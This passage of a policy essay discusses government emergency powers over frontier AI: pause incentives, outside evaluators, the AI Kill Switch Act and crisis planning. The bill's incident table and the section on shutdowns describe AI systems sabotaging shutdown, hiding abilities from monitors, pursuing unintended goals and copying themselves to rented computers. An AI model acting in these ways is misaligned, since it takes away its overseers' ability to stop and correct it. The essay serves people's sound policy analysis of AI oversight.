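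"Human control" is still a wish, because people who disagree about a model have no way to check it. Altman and Brockman tried to supply a number. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text:

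perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word of a text before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that gives the right word a probability of one in four every time has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability rises to one in two.

Anyone with access to the model could check whether it met a perplexity limit. But on 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a solution. Two rivals were now publicly debating how to define a limit,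 which they had not been doing a year earlier, but they still had no agreed measure like the tonnes of CFCs that the Montreal negotiators could count.

### Paying firms to produce and telling them to stop

Warp Speed's companies wanted its contracts, but an AI developer has reasons to resist a pause even if it thinks a pause would be wise. Suppose two developers would each lose $1 billion if both delayed a new model by three months. If only one delays, it loses $4 billion as customers leave, and its rival gains $3 billion. Each developer does better by not delaying, because it gains $3 billion instead of losing $1 billion if its rival delays, and avoids losing $4 billion if its rival doesn't.

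An order that binds every developer removes this problem. The closest precedent is the end of American car production. Car makers resisted even partial cuts in 1941, but stopped completely within about two months of Pearl Harbor. By then the country was at war, Donald Nelson had the power to give orders, and the companies had weapons contracts to fill their factories. Because all three changed at once, the case can't show which mattered most.

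The contracts do not seem to have been essential for obedience. Many smaller firms that made other civilian goods also had to stop, although they had no war work to replace that production. A wartime government could impose the loss. Having something else to sell probably mattered more for the car companies, which had the influence to fight the order. DuPont similarly backed limits on CFCs in 1986, when it expected to sell expensive substitutes.

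Restraint can also come quickly when customers have an alternative. When US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2021, people could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead. Pausing one AI model is similar, because its users can move to another. Pausing all the most capable models at once would leave users with older models or models from developers outside the government's reach.

Developers have started to slow down a little without being ordered to. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a real commercial sacrifice, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of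 two or three days.

Government requests have been less successful. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking codes. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, though they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards.

AI companies have been more willing to give outsiders access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees, and in November OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, including METR. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at the companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority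 METR has. The last objection is the most serious, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, saying they contained information that could speed up other developers. Firms had similar fears about the first wartime research contracts, and the government persuaded them by rewriting the patent clause. A law could likewise let evaluators show sensitive evidence to officials while keeping it from rival developers.

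### Orders that officials can reverse

Shutting down an AI model is easier to reverse than converting industry, because a company can turn the model back on the same day, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence. If a suspected flaw has a 2 per cent chance of being real and would cause $10 billion of damage, leaving the model running has an expected cost of $200 million. If a shutdown costs users and the developer $50 million a day, it is worth keeping the model offline for up to four days while experts check. The calculation favours a short shutdown order over an open-ended one, though METR's reviews suggest that nobody could justify the 2 per cent estimate.

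A shutdown works only while the developer controls every copy. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run. It would have the same problem if someone stole the weights or if the model copied itself to rented computers.

Engineers are working on parts of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to continue working. It also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid licence. This control would extend to stolen copies that depended on such chips, but not to copies running on chips already in use.

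### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for an emergency power over AI. As introduced, it would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the system, and would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", much longer than California allows for the most urgent cases.

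The power to give orders would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's office described the target as a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), but the text is stricter about timing. The Secretary must find that a covered incident has already occurred. There are four kinds:

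| Covered incident | How hard it would be to establish |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Fairly easy, if the company keeps good records |
| Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage | Easy, but only after the harm |
| A system hiding an ability, intention or action from its monitors | Hard, since investigators must discover what it hid |
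| Loss of control, meaning pursuit of a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Open to argument, because a minor fault could fit the words |

The last kind makes the trigger much wider than it first appears, because a customer-service agent that ignores an instruction and issues refunds is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The requirement that an order be "proportionate" should prevent a national shutdown in such a case, but would leave much to the Secretary's judgment.

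The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face break-in began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the break-in no longer counted as testing, because the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment and the models had left it. The unreleased model would still be a problem, because the bill applies to systems a company already offers to others. Some of the most capable models would therefore fall outside the bill until their release.

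A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the court would have no deadline for ruling. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day, which would use up $500 million of revenue in 25 days.

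The bill has better safeguards than an export-control letter because it requires a specified kind of incident, a report to Congress and a route to court. Its main weakness is that an order has no expiry date. The permitted measures are also open-ended, since the bill lists only what the Secretary's order "may include". A limit of, say, 14 days unless a court extended it would barely slow the response and would suit a measure that officials can reverse.

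Safety groups supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call, in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that no law now guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027. If Congress does not, he would have to reintroduce it in the next session, when he will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat and his party will control the chamber.

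### Going to court first

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would instead require court review first. Under the version Politico published on 16 October, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. This would protect companies from unexplained orders. Courts can also act quickly, as one did on the workplace vaccination rule.

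Government lawyers would have to prove an imminent catastrophe in days, which would be difficult. METR's reviewers had months and unusual access, and they still could not say confidently how dangerous Anthropic's models were. The lawyers would therefore probably win only when the danger was already obvious. Letting officials order a brief shutdown, then requiring a court's approval to continue it, would avoid both problems.

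Anthropic's draft was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on overseeing advanced AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part on state law.

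The same dispute has held up the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but a week later no revised bill had followed. Lieu, who is drafting his own testing and audit bill, also wants federal rules to be a minimum. The outcome matters for emergencies because state laws are now the main source of fast incident reports in the United States.

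### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the ability to regulate AI later, rather than regulate it heavily now or leave it to the market. They think "transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, could arrive within about ten years. They expect its benefits to outweigh its risks, but think nobody knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it. Expert agencies take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may not have them ready in time.

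The recommended preparations are reporting rules, whistleblower protection, information sharing between allied governments, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, tests before release, and security standards to prevent the theft of model weights. These would put capacity in place before it is needed, as mattered for Covid vaccines. Most of that capacity is knowledge and trained people, the kinds of preparation that lasted best.

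Winter and Bullock claim that the burden on companies would be negligible. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and voluntary security standards, but less plausible for the mandatory government tests they include, since a test that can never delay a release is not much use. They also argue that almost any measure that slightly improves the odds would be worth its cost. The Baltimore vaccine plant is a reason for caution, because the government paid for capacity there that failed when it was needed.

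China has a plan of this kind for AI emergencies. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security risks alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the same four phases as Chinese disaster law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

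Providers of public chatbots in China must also register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so Chinese regulators already have routine contact with the companies they would need in a crisis. But Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and that measures against catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. The plans are also untested, and even a rehearsed plan can fail, as the American one did after the 2019 pandemic exercise.

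Britain is further behind on AI legislation. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September. Ministers could perhaps use the Civil Contingencies Act in a severe AI emergency, but regulations made under it would not apply to a model running abroad.

### What else a government would need

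A legal power to stop a model is only one part of a response to an AI crisis. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to list the other parts in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, an illegitimate concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid planning only for the most likely version of each, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis on purpose, which gives eight scenarios per kind.

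They then matched the scenarios with actions a government might take, each applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each pair, they judged whether the action was relevant, whether a government could take it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. Afterwards, they scored its effectiveness and side effects.

They judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not act in time unless it had prepared. Biological and cyber attacks were partial exceptions, because agencies already handle similar emergencies. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²).

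Coordination between institutions was useful in more scenarios than any other rated capability but decisive in only 4 per cent of them, while containing deployed models was decisive in 32 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues treat these numbers as illustrations because they did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. The result still fits the failure of the first US Covid test, where the lack of a working quality system made the other parts ineffective. Mengesha and colleagues also think other AI plans, including a plan for loss of control from the research organisation RAND, cover too narrow a range of scenarios.

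### Objections from critics of the kill switch and from accelerationists

Klaassen and Frazier argue that lawmakers have left three things dangerously unclear: who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off, and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act clearly specifies who would give the order. It is weaker on what would be switched off, because one model can run inside thousands of other companies' products, and an order to stop it might affect a hospital as well as a chatbot. The bill calls for officials to consider such disruption when they write its rules, and to think about moving users to an older version of the model. Because the definition of loss of control is vague, it remains largely unclear when a shutdown would be justified.

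The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch itself would cause the disaster. Engineers should take one version of this worry seriously, since a central means of shutting down many systems would be an attractive target for an enemy. However, the bill does not require a central switch. Each company would keep its own, and most can presumably already turn off a model they run on their own servers.

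Others would rather use crisis methods to build AI faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the US government eventually ban private work on the most powerful systems and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" instead. (AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The government would no longer need companies to cooperate, because it would do the work itself. But the developer and its regulator would then be part of the same government, and the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to a technology that thousands of companies already use.

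An AI version of Operation Warp Speed makes more sense for defences than for the models themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has called for "defensive acceleration", which would favour technologies that protect people. A government could, for example, commit in advance to pay for each flaw that a developer's model found and fixed in widely used software. The government could count the repairs, and the company would have something to sell while its newest model stayed off the market. If a three-month delay cost the company $1 billion and defensive work earned it $600 million, the net cost would be $400 million. But payments tied to a delay would reward whoever had built the most dangerous model, so the government would do better to buy repairs from any developer who could make them.
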